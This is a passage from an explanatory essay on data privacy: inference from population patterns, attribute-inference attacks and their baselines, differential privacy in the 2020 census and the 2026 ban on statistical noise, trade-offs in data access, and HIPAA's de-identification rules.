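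Removing names prevents neither inference. The analyst's ten records already had no names, and the model could learn how illness varies with details such as age and job without them.

But the inferences can be wrong for different reasons. The analyst's 90 percent does not depend on whether the ten people are alike in other respects, because one of the ten records is Alice's. The model's 60 percent is reliable only if Alice resembles the patients whose records were used to train it. Hospital patients are sicker than most people, so the model may greatly overestimate the risk for someone who has never needed a hospital.

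Differential privacy does not prevent the model's prediction either, because it limits only what anyone learns about Alice from her own record. It could not hide Turing's height for the same reason. If 10,000 of the hospital's patients shared Alice's age, sex, job and prescriptions, and 6,000 of them had liver disease, the noise would hardly change counts that large. The published share would still be about 60 percent, whether or not Alice was one of the patients.

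A dispute over the 2020 American census produced a real example. Kenny and colleagues used census data to predict the ethnicity of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from their surnames and addresses. The predictions were about as accurate with differentially private data as with the 2010 data, which they took as a sign that differential privacy might not protect everyone's privacy. In *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, ten researchers replied that the method had worked as intended, because it is supposed to preserve patterns in the population.

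Narayanan and colleagues write that privacy suffers "whenever an inference of a sensitive attribute can be made". Taken literally, that includes the model's prediction about Alice, which the method they recommend does not prevent. Elsewhere they describe that method's guarantee more carefully, as a limit on what an attacker learns because a person's data was included.

### Whether a prediction counts as a disclosure

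In *Tragedy of the Data Commons*, Yakowitz argues that inferences from groups are not disclosures. She objects to a definition by the computer scientists Justin Brickell and Vitaly Shmatikov, under which a release breaches privacy if a sensitive trait is more or less common in some subgroup than in the whole dataset. She replies that data are useful because of such differences. If cancer is unusually common in one town, for instance, researchers can look for the cause. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) objects similarly to comparing what an observer knows about someone before and after a release. By that standard, publishing the fact that smoking causes cancer would violate privacy.

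The ten researchers who answered Kenny and colleagues use the same example. If you learn that Mr S., a 40-year-old, smokes, you can infer that he has a raised risk of cancer. Scientists established the link between smoking and cancer before he was born, so their research cannot have violated his privacy. Yakowitz should have counted the ten researchers as allies. She lists differential privacy among the definitions that treat group inferences as breaches, but differential privacy permits such inferences.

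Yakowitz also argues that group statistics are often poor predictors for individuals, and that privacy law has never tried to stop people from speculating ignorantly about one another. She points out that data can refute stereotypes, citing as one example a study that found no difference in cognitive skills between Black and white babies at nine months. She adds that courts had shown little sympathy for complaints about group inferences. In 2008 a federal court in California held that a pharmacy had not broken its assurances to customers by giving a marketing firm prescription records without names.

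Narayanan and Felten see a double standard in such arguments. Cavoukian and Castro praised the benefits of big data, many of which come from predictions that are only probably right, yet they dismissed a re-identification that was no better than "the flip of a coin". Narayanan and Felten point out that people are excited about personal genomics because it predicts some diseases slightly better than before, and that a test as good as a coin flip would be an extraordinary success.

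They are right that a weak prediction can matter. Suppose that 2 percent of an insurer's applicants have liver disease, and that a model picks out a group in which 20 percent do. Yakowitz could fairly say that the prediction reveals little about any one member of the group. But members are ten times as likely to have the disease as the average applicant, so the insurer may still save money by rejecting them all, even though 80 of every 100 people it refuses to cover do not have the disease.

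The charge of inconsistency is less convincing. If researchers report that a solvent damages the liver, Alice can avoid the solvent. If an insurer then rejects her because she used to work with it, the insurer's decision is a separate act, so it is consistent to welcome the research and object to the rejection.

Jayaraman and Evans (2022) observe in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* that the source of an inference makes no difference to the person it harms. Han and Wang similarly argue in *Sensitive Disclosures under Differential Privacy Guarantees* that accurate inferences from other people's records can disclose private facts about someone, even when the published answers satisfy differential privacy.

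An insurer might reply that Alice gave it her age, job and prescriptions willingly. *Inferences and the Right to Privacy* discusses the principle that someone who gives up privacy over some information also gives up privacy over whatever others infer from it. The principle is hard to accept when the inference depends on thousands of hospital records that Alice has never seen, because she could not have known what her answers would reveal.

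### What a model reveals beyond population patterns

Suppose an attacker correctly guesses the sex of 98 percent of the construction workers in an anonymised dataset of professions. Francis and Wagner (2025), in *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures*, point out that if 98 percent of construction workers are men, the attacker may have answered "male" every time. To find out what a release reveals about the people in it, researchers need a baseline: how well someone could guess the same facts without those people's records.

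Some alarming results looked weaker once researchers used a better baseline. In 2014 Matthew Fredrikson and colleagues studied a model that recommends doses of the blood thinner warfarin, and concluded that an attacker could use it to infer patients' genetic markers. Their attack appeared to be 22 percent more precise than guessing from how common each marker was. According to Francis and Wagner, the advantage falls to 3 percent when the baseline is the same attack on patients whose records were not used to train the model.

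The same thing happened with the 2010 American census. In 2019 John Abowd of the Census Bureau reported that an attacker could use the published tables to reconstruct the records of 46 percent of the population and re-identify 17 percent. Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper found that assigning traits at random from national statistics reconstructed records about as well. Abowd presented evidence that the attack revealed people's race and ethnicity, but Francis showed in 2022 that an attacker could infer these even more accurately by assuming everyone belonged to the largest racial or ethnic group in their census block.

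That assumption is always wrong for people outside the largest group, so in 2023 Abowd and colleagues examined them separately. They could predict race and ethnicity with 95 percent precision for about 900,000 people, or 0.3 percent of the population. Because an average over everyone would have hidden this result, Francis and Wagner measure both how often an attack's confident guesses are right and how many people those guesses cover. Using this measure and a stricter baseline on moderately anonymised data, they found a risk in more than a quarter of the attacks that the usual method had labelled safe.

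Jayaraman and Evans compared attacks on a medical model with imputation, the statistical term for filling in a missing value from the rest of a record and from patterns in similar data. They wanted to know whether the attackers were doing anything more than that.

1. They trained a model on 50,000 Texas hospital records to predict which of 100 surgical procedures a patient had undergone.
2. They imagined an attacker who knew everything in a patient's record except ethnicity and wanted to find Hispanic patients, who made up 28 percent of the total.
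3. They gave the attacker complete records of some other patients, from which to learn the general pattern.
4. The attacker then chose, from 10,000 patients whose records had trained the model, the 100 who seemed most likely to be Hispanic.

The table gives the share of those 100 who really were Hispanic.

| Other records the attacker has | Imputation alone | Imputation and queries to the model | Imputation and the model's internal workings |
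|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62 percent | 60 percent | 64 percent |
| 500 | 39 percent | 42 percent | 51 percent |
| 50 | 24 percent | 33 percent | 50 percent |

An attacker with 5,000 other records gained almost nothing from the model. Across all their tests, Jayaraman and Evans found that querying a model rarely revealed anything that imputation could not. Earlier attacks looked no better, as three of the four attacks they compared were less accurate than always guessing "not Hispanic", which was right for 72 percent of the Texas patients.

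An attacker who could inspect the model's internal workings did benefit from it when other records were scarce, but mostly because the model supplied population patterns that the attacker lacked. The attack worked about as well on patients whose records were not in the training data as on those whose records were. It also worked about as well when the researchers trained the model with differential privacy at an epsilon of 1, although the model's accuracy on new patients fell from 46 to 30 percent.

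Refusing to contribute would not have helped most of the exposed patients either. Jayaraman and Evans identified an average of 39 Hispanic patients whom the attack on the model's internal workings found and imputation missed. When they retrained the model without these patients' records, about 23 of the 39 were still exposed, as were about 11 others who had not been exposed before.

These experiments are better evidence about where the information comes from than about how much harm a real model would do. An attacker with only 50 records did slightly worse than random guessing, an easy baseline to beat, and anybody can look up the ethnic make-up of a Texas county. The patterns behind a rare illness may be much harder to find in public sources, so a model of that illness could help an attacker more.

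Later studies have found a similar pattern. *DeSIA* (2025) calls the failure to compare attacks with imputation the "imputation issue" and notes that some recent studies test attacks with and without access to the model. *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability* (2025) examined occupational groups in which the sensitive trait was unusually easy to predict. Attacks on the model beat imputation from the imperfect data an attacker might realistically have, but with ideal data, imputation did about as well in two of the three groups. *Neighborhood Watch* (2026) applies a similar baseline to artificial records to check whether they reveal more about the people in the original data than general patterns would.

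### Traits inferred from writing

In 2023 Robin Staab and colleagues showed that language models could infer a writer's age, location and occupation from indirect clues in ordinary text, as *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026) recounts. *Beyond PII* (2025) adds income and sex, and notes that some models can also infer traits from images. Computer programs had profiled authors for years, but language models do it more accurately and for many more people.

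Here the model uses patterns from other people's writing to interpret the clues a person supplies. Leaving Alice's posts out of the training data would not protect her from someone who gives those posts to the model afterwards.

It is harder to judge how much the models improve on guesswork. In the test that *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) describes, an attacker uses a model to read a user's texts and guess several traits, aiming to get as many right as possible. Accuracy alone has the same weakness here as in the construction-worker example. If 80 percent of a forum's users were men, a program that always answered "male" would be right 80 percent of the time without reading any posts. *Beyond PII* also reports a shortage of real-world data for testing such inferences.

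*InferPriv* (2026) tests a newer risk, that of an AI assistant revealing private facts when it knows a user's history and writes messages on the user's behalf. Another model sees only the outgoing message and gets up to three guesses at the private fact behind it. A request for transport or a particular meal does not count as a private fact, but the reason for the request may. For example, an assistant might ask a caterer for low-potassium food and decline every meeting on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays. A reader could guess that the user is on dialysis, although the message mentions no illness.

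### Five rules applied to one health model

Two uses of the model that estimates Alice's chance of liver disease can help compare possible rules. An insurer might use it to charge her more, while a clinic might use it to decide whom to invite for a scan.

Omar, unlike Alice, was a patient at the hospital, and his record helped train the model. An outsider might be able to use the model to find out that his record was in the training data, and therefore that he had been a patient there. *Hidden Risks of Jev* reviews methods for doing this. It also describes work by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, who showed that queries can make a model repeat parts of its training data word for word, including personal information.

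| Rule | The insurer charges Alice more | The clinic offers Alice a scan | An outsider learns about Omar |
|---|---|---|---|
| The releaser must justify the release | Not prevented | Usually allowed | Made harder |
| A contract bans inferences about particular people | Banned if the insurer signed | Banned if the clinic signed | Banned if the outsider signed |
| The law limits how people use predictions | Banned if the law covers insurance | Allowed | Not prevented |
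| Risky inferences must be reasonable | The insurer must justify it | The clinic may have to justify it | Not prevented |
| The model is personal data unless shown to be anonymous | Not prevented by this test | Allowed, perhaps with extra duties | Made harder |

Only the contract bans both harmful uses, and it bans the scan as well.

A burden on the releaser applies when the hospital decides whether to hand over its records. The hospital would have to explain why the company needs them, when it could train the model on the hospital's own computers or use differential privacy. This helps Omar but not Alice. Narayanan and colleagues would let a releaser who uses provable privacy skip the precautions and weigh the risks against the benefits instead. But differential privacy does not measure the risk of harm to people outside the data, so the hospital could give an insurer the model without considering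 Alice. If regulators extended the burden to such harm, the hospital would have to foresee every use of the model, and it might then refuse the clinic too.

Narayanan and colleagues suggest the contractual ban in their advice on scientific research. Users of the State Inpatient Databases promise not to use the data "to identify any person". Narayanan and colleagues would add wording from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection regulator, so that the promise also forbids using the data "to infer information about" a particular person. This would close a gap, because the analyst with Alice's ten records never identifies hers and could claim to have kept the original promise.

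The same wording forbids too much when applied to a model. A clinic that trains a model on the data and then estimates Alice's risk is inferring information about a particular person, even if she asked for the estimate. The clause might also have ruled out the Heritage Health Prize, whose contestants had to predict how long individual patients would spend in hospital. A narrower clause, covering only people whose records are in the data, could let the clinic help Alice but would also let the insurer charge her more. Either version binds only those who sign it, so an insurer that bought the finished model from the company might not be bound unless the contract also covered models made from the data.

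Limits on use avoid these problems because they apply regardless of where a prediction came from. A law that stopped insurers from setting prices by predicted illness would protect Alice from both this model and a language model that had processed her posts, without restricting the clinic. Narayanan and colleagues move towards this kind of rule in their advice on companies that track people without collecting names.

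Lawmakers would have to decide which uses are harmful. In *Big Data Threats*, Wu separates three dangers that people often group together as privacy problems: the feeling of being watched, the disclosure of information outside its original setting, and unequal treatment. The American retailer Target raised all three when it used purchase records to estimate which customers were pregnant and sent those women coupons for baby products. Some shoppers might feel uneasy that Target could tell. A father supposedly learned of his daughter's pregnancy from the coupons. Target also gave pregnant women different offers than it gave other customers. A ban on discriminatory prices would address only part of the unequal treatment and neither of the other two dangers.

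The main weakness of limits on use is enforcement. Wu observes that it may be far easier to regulate the collection of information than to detect its misuse. An insurer could call its prediction a "lifestyle score" and mix it with dozens of other factors, and Alice would see only the price. Limits on use also do little to protect Omar, since a rule about insurance is unlikely to deter an outsider willing to extract his record.

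Wachter and Mittelstadt, in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, try to make such predictions visible. They argue that European law gives people some control over the data organisations collect about them, but much less over the conclusions organisations draw from it. They call inferences "economy class" personal data because people have weaker rights to see, correct or delete them. The European Court of Justice has held that data protection law is not meant to ensure that decisions about people are accurate. Anyone who wants to challenge an assessment must rely on sector-specific laws, such as those governing insurance.

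Their proposed right would cover "high-risk inferences". These are inferences that invade privacy or damage a reputation, or that are hard to verify but inform important decisions. Before making one, an organisation would have to explain:

1. why the data is an acceptable basis for the inference;
2. why the inference is relevant and acceptable for its purpose;
3. whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable.

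People could challenge unreasonable inferences afterwards. A 2018 summary of the proposal on Oxford Law Blogs adds minimum standards for testing the methods before and after deployment.

The insurer would have to justify using prescriptions to predict liver disease. Its predictions might be too inaccurate to defend, since a model trained on hospital patients may exaggerate the risk for everyone else. Even if they were accurate, a regulator could decide that illness was an unacceptable basis for the price. The clinic would probably have an easier case, but it might still have to prepare the same explanations before inviting anyone for a scan.

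This precautionary rule applies to the inference rather than the release, because the inference is what harms Alice. Somebody still has to decide what counts as acceptable. Wachter and Mittelstadt recognise that the right would have to be balanced against trade secrets, freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business. The rule would not help Omar, because someone who secretly extracts his record would not submit a justification.

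The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, has addressed Omar's position. At the request of the Irish authority, it adopted *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) in December 2024. The opinion concerns the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which does not apply to anonymous information. The Board rejected the idea that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. Regulators should decide case by case, and should accept that a model is anonymous only if two things are very unlikely:

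- that someone could extract personal data about the people whose data trained it;
- that queries to the model would produce such data, intentionally or not.

*EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, emphasises that the developer must demonstrate this with evidence. The opinion is therefore precautionary too. However, the evidence may include resistance to the latest attacks, which does not guarantee resistance to later ones. A developer whose model is safe may also fail to prove it, and would then have duties under the GDPR that protect nobody.

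The test also covers probabilistic extraction. Any accurate medical model allows probable guesses about the patients in its training data, just as it does about everyone else. Read literally, the test could therefore classify the most useful models as personal data even if they reveal nothing specific to those patients. Regulators could avoid this by asking, as Jayaraman and Evans did, how much better an attacker does on patients in the training data than on similar patients outside it.

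Alice's data did not train the model, so the test does not cover her. A model can be anonymous in the EDPB's sense and still predict her illness accurately. The GDPR applies when the insurer collects her details and enters them into the model, but she has only the weaker rights over inferences that Wachter and Mittelstadt describe.

If the company obtained Omar's record unlawfully but can show that it later made the model anonymous and that running it involves no personal data, the Board considers that the GDPR no longer applies to the model's operation. The original breach should then not affect whether the company, or anyone who buys the model, may keep using it.

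## What restricting access to data costs

All these rules would also prevent some useful uses of data. A hospital that doesn't share its records protects Omar, but a researcher who might have used them to find a better treatment never sees them. Critics of the precautionary approach argue that its supporters give such losses too little weight.

### Does precaution forbid everything?

In *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), Sunstein argued that a strong precautionary principle forbids "all courses of action, including inaction". A regulator who keeps a new drug off the market until its maker proves it safe also leaves patients untreated, and some may die. If uncertain harm is a reason to forbid selling the drug, it is also a reason to forbid withholding it. Sunstein thought the principle seems to give clear advice only because people notice some dangers and overlook others. They worry more about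 losing what they have than about missing a gain.

Narayanan and colleagues accept that losing medical advances is itself an uncertain risk. They reply with an argument from the legal scholar Noah Sachs, whose version of the precautionary principle does not require anyone "to prove zero risk" or prohibit every activity that might be dangerous. Sachs was defending strong precaution and they call their own version weak, but the reply works for both, because a duty to give reasons does not paralyse anyone. A hospital that can explain why three universities need its records, for example, may share them.

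However, the hospital must justify releasing its records but not withholding them. AOL dismissed the employee responsible for publishing its search logs, while an official who turns down a useful request rarely suffers for it. Even a mild burden of proof could therefore lead to more refusals than the risks warrant. *Tragedy of the Data Commons* adds that government agencies sometimes cite privacy to avoid releasing information that would embarrass them. Requiring holders to justify refusals as well would reduce both problems.

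Withholding data can also cause irreversible harm. If a hospital delays publishing its data by a year, a patient who needed the resulting treatment may die in the meantime.

In *Privacy Law's Precautionary Principle Problem*, Thierer (2014) objects that precautionary privacy rules treat innovation as "guilty until proven innocent". He expects such rules to bring fewer services, higher prices and slower growth. He would keep preventive rules for extreme dangers, such as direct threats to physical safety, and otherwise rely on education, social pressure and self-regulation.

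Thierer wrote before the 2015 proposal, mainly about companies that collect their customers' data. He also calls such rules paternalistic, because they override the choices of people who willingly exchange data for a free service. That objection is weak against limits on publishing hospital records, since patients usually had no choice about publication.

Thierer argues that laws to control information will mostly fail because information is extremely hard to contain once it is out. Narayanan and colleagues conclude from the same fact that the time for caution is before release. Their conclusion is more convincing for a dataset that has not yet been released.

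Raphaël Gellert criticises the opposite tendency in *Data protection* (2015). He distinguishes the regulation of risk from regulation through risk, or "the risk management of everything", and tentatively offers precaution as an alternative to the second. Ontario's guidelines show why someone might want an alternative, because a hospital can follow every step and publish a file with a 9 percent risk without anyone asking whether the research is worth it. Supporters of the risk-based approach often appeal to the benefits of data, but the guidelines' risk calculation doesn't include them.

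### Research that relied on shared records

Yakowitz uses "data commons" to mean anonymised data that researchers can obtain with minimal barriers. She argues that many important studies would have been impossible without it. Besides the study of nine-month-old babies, she cites Jeffrey Grogger's research on American welfare reform, which suggested that work requirements and time limits may have no effect on marriage or birth rates. She also cites a 2001 paper by John Donohue and Steven Levitt, which attributed much of the fall in crime in the 1990s to the legalisation of abortion a generation earlier.

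These examples are evidence for sharing data, but not always for publishing it. The study of babies used federal survey data that researchers can obtain only under licence, which is the kind of access Narayanan and colleagues recommend. Donohue and Levitt relied largely on figures for whole states. In 2005 Christopher Foote and Christopher Goetz, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, found that a programming error had left out a statistical control that the paper described. They could find the error because they were able to rerun the analysis. This is a good argument for giving critics access to data, but Foote and Goetz could also have rerun the analysis under a licence.

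Yakowitz's title refers to the danger that people will withdraw their records. Someone who withdraws avoids a remote risk of re-identification and still benefits from research on everyone else. She compares this to refusing a vaccine while relying on other people's immunity. If enough people withdraw, the remaining data becomes much less useful. But this argument does not clearly favour open publication, because people may be more willing to leave their records in a dataset if only approved researchers can see it.

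Her own proposal would give legal immunity to organisations that use basic methods to anonymise their data, and would heavily punish anyone who deliberately re-identifies people. It depends on her claim that the risks rarely, if ever, materialise. In 2011 she knew of no improper re-identification of a research dataset, but successful attackers keep quiet. Because they do, a criminal penalty might deter a university researcher but would do little to stop a suspicious husband searching at home.

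### Why the Census Bureau added noise in 2020

American law requires the Census Bureau to keep people's answers confidential. Yet officials need its counts, some for single city blocks, to draw electoral districts and plan services. From 1990 the Bureau protected confidentiality partly by swapping the records of some households with those of similar households elsewhere.

After the 2010 census, the Census Bureau tested whether an outsider could reconstruct individual records from its published tables. To see how this is possible, suppose the tables for a block with three residents report one man and two women, a mean age of 40, a median age of 36, and a mean age of 30 for the women.

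1. The three ages add up to 120, and the women's ages add up to 60, so the man is 60.
2. The median age is 36, so one of the women must be 36.
3. The other woman is therefore 24.

The Bureau's computers did the same with billions of published figures. Its staff then matched the reconstructed records with commercial lists by block, sex and age, which gave them names for about 138 million people. When they checked these names against the confidential census records, about 52 million were right, or 17 percent of the population, the figure Abowd reported in 2019. An outsider could not have made that check, so they would not have known which names were right, and most were wrong. Ruggles and Van Riper showed that much of the reconstruction was no more accurate than chance.

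The Bureau nevertheless decided it needed stronger protection. Officials pointed to faster computers and the wider availability of voter lists and commercial data, according to CT Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026). Mather notes in *Big news on disclosure avoidance* (2026) that the Bureau found swapping was not designed to resist reconstruction.

The Census Bureau adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census. It added random noise to counts at every level from the nation to the block, then adjusted them so that none was negative and the counts for smaller areas added up to those for larger ones. It left each state's total population exact, because these totals determine how many seats each state has in the House of Representatives.

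The adjustments caused their own errors. If a block has no residents from a particular group, noise can only raise that group's count, because a published count cannot fall below zero. The adjusted data therefore tended to overcount small groups and undercount large ones. In 2022 the *New York Times* described a Chicago block where the census had counted 14 residents, although the block consisted of a bend in the river.

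### How much accuracy the noise cost

Researchers measured the losses in trial versions of the method, which the Bureau had applied to 2010 census data. In 2020, Alexis Santos-Lozada and colleagues recalculated death rates using one version and found large changes for ethnic minorities in small and rural areas. In 2021, Kenny and colleagues found that another version undercounted precincts that were racially or politically mixed. They warned that districts drawn from such data could break the rule that districts must have equal populations. Alabama sued to stop the new method but dropped the case, and states drew their districts from the noisy data.

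The Bureau had responded to complaints by adding less noise, raising the total epsilon from 6 in the first trial data in 2019 to 19.61 in the settings it chose for the redistricting data in 2021. In 2024 Kenny and colleagues estimated that the later method was about as accurate as swapping. The errors from both were generally no larger than those from other sources, although they could be substantial in places with few people. Other errors in the census are large. The 2020 count missed about 5 percent of Hispanic residents, for example, which matters far more to a big city than the added noise.

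The Bureau achieved this improvement by weakening the privacy guarantee. With an epsilon of 19.61, someone's suspicion about a person could in theory rise from 1 percent to near certainty. The 2020 census therefore doesn't show whether a statistical agency can give a strong guarantee without ruining its data, because the Bureau did not give one. The trial versions, which used smaller epsilons, are better evidence, and they suggest that a strong guarantee would have made the data for small places much less accurate.

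Hotz and colleagues (2022) criticized the Bureau's approach more broadly in *Balancing data privacy and usability in the federal statistical system*. They argued that officials had given too little weight to the social benefits of usable data. They also argued that differential privacy uses the wrong measure of risk, because it limits how much a person's participation adds to the risk that somebody will learn their confidential information, while people should care about the total risk. They warned that synthetic data, in which artificial records replace real ones, would make some kinds of research unreliable in unknown ways, and they wanted more study of both methods before agencies used them widely.

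Jarmin and colleagues (2023), who included senior Bureau officials, defended the comparison behind differential privacy in *An in-depth examination of requirements for disclosure risk assessment*. They concluded that no measure of risk meets every reasonable requirement, and that total risk meets the fewest. They added that many complaints about differential privacy would apply to anything short of unrestricted access to the confidential records.

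Hotz and colleagues are right that a worried resident wants to know the total risk. But the Bureau cannot calculate it without deciding what attackers already know, the same difficulty El Emam faced with the Heritage data. Part of the total risk comes from facts about whole populations, like the average that revealed Turing's height. Their demand that the Bureau weigh the benefits is harder to dismiss, because epsilon does not reflect what the data is for.

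### The ban on noise

On 4 June 2026 the government abandoned the policy. The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) forbids the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) from adding noise to any statistics they publish. The agencies must instead make figures less detailed, for example by rounding them or combining areas, and may withhold figures only as a last resort. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) explains that swapping and synthetic data also count as noise. Statistics already published, including those from 2020, stay as they are.

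The order made accuracy the priority but left the duty of confidentiality in place. Hart (2026) reports in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* that the Bureau's leaders repeatedly described a trade-off between accuracy, detail and confidentiality at a statisticians' conference in August. "There will be consequences," said Michael Hawes, who chaired the session. If an agency removes the noise and holds confidentiality constant, it has to give up detail.

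Withholding one figure often means withholding others. Suppose a county table lists 12, 8, 15 and 2 disabled veterans in four towns, and a total of 37. If the Bureau removes only the 2, a reader can recover it by subtracting the other three figures from the total. The Bureau must therefore also remove another town's figure or the total, even though neither would have identified anyone.

Rounding has a different drawback. Suppose a charity wants to know how many disabled veterans live in 100 villages, each of which has two:

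| Method | Published figure for one village | Sum for all 100 villages (true total 200) |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding to the nearest five | 0 | 0 |
| Withholding small counts | None | Unknown |
| Noise with an epsilon of 1 | Usually between −1 and 5 | Near 200, with a typical error of 14 |
| Rounding up or down at random | 0 or 5 | Near 200, with a typical error of about 25 |

The last method publishes 5 with a probability of two in five and 0 otherwise, so the published figures are right on average. According to Hart, the Bureau may still round at random if it approves the method for each product separately, but not for the 2030 census. This exception is hard to reconcile with a ban on random changes. The Bureau could also publish an exact total for the whole county, but that wouldn't help a charity whose 100 villages cross county lines.

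In *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products” (DAO 216-26)* (2026), APDU, an association of people who use public data, expects rural areas to lose the most. In Kansas, 33 counties have fewer than 4,000 inhabitants. Schools that plan using counts of children at each age might get only counts for five-year or ten-year age groups. APDU also notes that even critics of the 2020 method have expressed deep concern about the ban.

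Some statistics exist only because noise protects them. EIG's *A new threat to economic data* cites detailed figures on hiring and earnings by industry, place and type of worker. These figures draw on unemployment-insurance records that states supply voluntarily, and Hart reports that about a dozen states' agreements require noise. The Bureau will keep adding noise to these figures until the agreements change. If a state refused, the public could end up with less data under a policy meant to make the data more accurate.

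BEA takes a more favourable view. It was about to add noise to some of its statistics but has turned to rounding and aggregation instead. It says this lets it publish more data while protecting the companies that answer its surveys. Rounding may well be better than leaving cells blank, but in its statement BEA does not compare rounding with the noise it had planned to use.

The order fits neither side of the dispute over de-identification, because it bans both the provable method that Narayanan and colleagues wanted governments to adopt and swapping, which a risk-based custodian might choose. Desfontaines argues in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* that taking away useful tools does not remove the underlying trade-offs. The choice of epsilon was also open to criticism. Hart told the conference that the Bureau had long presented it as a technical matter when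 it was a policy decision about acceptable risk.

The first effect was delay. On 4 August the Bureau postponed the 2025 results of the American Community Survey, its large yearly household survey, without setting a new date. The Census Project (2026), a coalition of data users, blamed the order for the delay. The results, the survey's first under the new policy, came out on 29 October, according to CTData's *The Census Bureau Has Implemented a New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026). On 4 December the Census Bureau (2026) was still working towards a January release of the five-year figures, which combine several years of answers to cover smaller places.

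The loss of detail will take longer to measure. The survey will not comply fully until 2029, and the Bureau plans to publish trial data for the 2030 census in mid-2027. The government has also proposed dropping the questions on race and ethnicity from that census, according to CTData (2026). APDU says that officials have cited the order as a reason for removing some demographic questions. Dropping a question means that even researchers with access to a secure room won't have that data.

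Opponents of differential privacy have had less success in court. America First Legal, co-founded by President Trump's adviser Stephen Miller, sued in 2025 to force the Bureau to issue new 2020 results. Three federal judges dismissed the case in February 2026 because the plaintiffs had waited too long, according to Beecher Local's *Census Bureau plans 2030 count as 2020 lawsuit continues* (2026).

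### What survives when access is controlled

People who need the missing detail can apply to use the original records at one of the Bureau's secure research centres. They must get permission for their project, swear to keep the data confidential and work inside the facility. APDU warns of high costs and bottlenecks, and notes that many rural communities have no centre nearby and no staff to send. Foreign researchers are normally eligible only if they have lived in the United States for three of the previous five years.

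The centres do produce important research. In *How Does Data Access Shape Science?* (2023), Abhishek Nagaraj and Matteo Tranchero found that as the Bureau opened more centres, economists who gained one nearby published more in leading journals and were cited more often in policy documents. This is good evidence that researchers can do valuable work under tight control. It also implies that researchers elsewhere had been missing opportunities to do such work, often because the nearest centre was too far away.

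Nagaraj and two other colleagues had found a similar effect with satellite images, which raise few privacy problems. When the American Landsat programme cut its prices and relaxed its rules on sharing, scientists produced more and better research with the images. Scientists in developing countries and at lower-ranked institutions gained most. Barriers to personal data may exclude the same people, though fees and travel are easier to remove than a confidentiality requirement.

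Some controls are much lighter, such as the agreement that users of the State Inpatient Databases sign. Such agreements give researchers nearly everything that publication would, but they protect patients less than a locked room does, because the data holder can't see what happens on a researcher's computer. They also suit scientists better than journalists, who may not know what they are looking for or may be unable to describe it to the agency they are investigating.

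Synthetic data can reduce the waiting. The Census Bureau used it for an income survey that it had linked to tax and benefit records. Researchers wrote and tested their programs on artificial records, then sent the programs to the Bureau, which ran them on the real records, checked the results for disclosures and returned them. Researchers can still miss an unexpected pattern if nothing in the artificial records leads them to test for it, and someone has to pay the staff who run the programs. Hart reports that the Bureau may continue to use synthetic data to develop programs, as long as it does not publish artificial records as the final product.

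If a remote query service is open to all, nobody has to travel or wait for a project to be approved. Such a service works well for counting people or comparing averages, but it is much less useful for looking through individual records for mistakes, as the critics of the breakfast cereal study did. The data holder must also limit the number of accurate answers to prevent reconstruction. Under the ban, the Census Bureau could not use noise for this in a public service, and would have to round its answers or refuse some questions.

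The order still lets outside researchers at the secure centres protect their results with noise if they publish a report under their own names, with a disclaimer. A university economist with access can therefore use a method that the Bureau may not use when it publishes figures for a rural county.

### Studies that nobody carried out

Studies that are never carried out leave no record, like attacks that are never reported. A researcher who hears that approval takes months may choose another subject without ever applying, so even a count of rejected applications would miss the loss. Nobody can predict which dataset will lead to a discovery, any more than they can list the auxiliary information that will appear over the next twenty years.

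Published research is a biased guide to the benefits of data access, much as published attacks are to the risks. Yakowitz's examples show what people achieved with the data they had, but not how much of it they would have achieved under a licence. Publications also omit many benefits, such as when a county uses census data to put a new school in the right place.

The benefits lost by restricting data are somewhat easier to study than secret re-identification attacks. Researchers can compare the work done before and after a research centre opens, as Nagaraj and Tranchero did, but people who secretly re-identify others don't publish anything that researchers could count.

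A custodian choosing between publication and controlled access needs to weigh only the extra benefit of publication against its extra risk. If publishing a file would bring benefits worth 100 and licensing it to researchers would bring 90, the custodian would weigh the remaining 10 against the additional risk. The difference may be that small for a medical dataset used mainly by universities, but it could be most of the value of census tables, which county officials and local charities use without applying for access.

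## How laws decide when data counts as anonymous

A hospital that chooses between publication and controlled access also has to follow the law. Most privacy laws barely regulate anonymous data, so it matters a great deal how a file comes to count as anonymous. The laws differ on who has to show that a file is anonymous and what they have to show.

### HIPAA's list and its expert route

HIPAA gives American hospitals and insurers two ways to de-identify their records. The simpler is to remove 18 kinds of detail, including names, phone numbers, email addresses, full-face photographs, and account and device numbers. Dates may give only the year, and everyone aged 90 or over goes into one group. The first three digits of the ZIP code may stay if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover. The hospital or insurer must also have no "actual knowledge" that someone could use the remaining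 details to identify a patient.

This method does not require anyone to estimate a risk. Birth year, sex and area alone identify almost nobody, but the list does not mention diagnoses or occupations. The Department of Health and Human Services, which enforces HIPAA, said in 2012 guidance that a hospital would have actual knowledge if, for instance, a record described the patient as a former president of the state university. It also said that merely knowing about published re-identification research does not count as actual knowledge, so a hospital familiar with the research on linkage attacks could still rely on the list.

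The other way is to hire an expert in statistical methods. The expert must find that the risk of an anticipated recipient identifying a patient, using the data alone or with other reasonably available information, is "very small", and must document the analysis. The department has set no numerical limit and does not require the expert to hold a particular degree. Because the test depends on who will receive the data, an expert can approve more detail for a university under contract than for the public.

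HIPAA's expert determination method writes the risk-based approach into law and makes the hospital justify treating its data as anonymous. However, the hospital chooses and pays the expert, and no regulator has to approve the result. Some experts set their approval to expire after a few years because new outside data may change their conclusion, but HIPAA does not require this.

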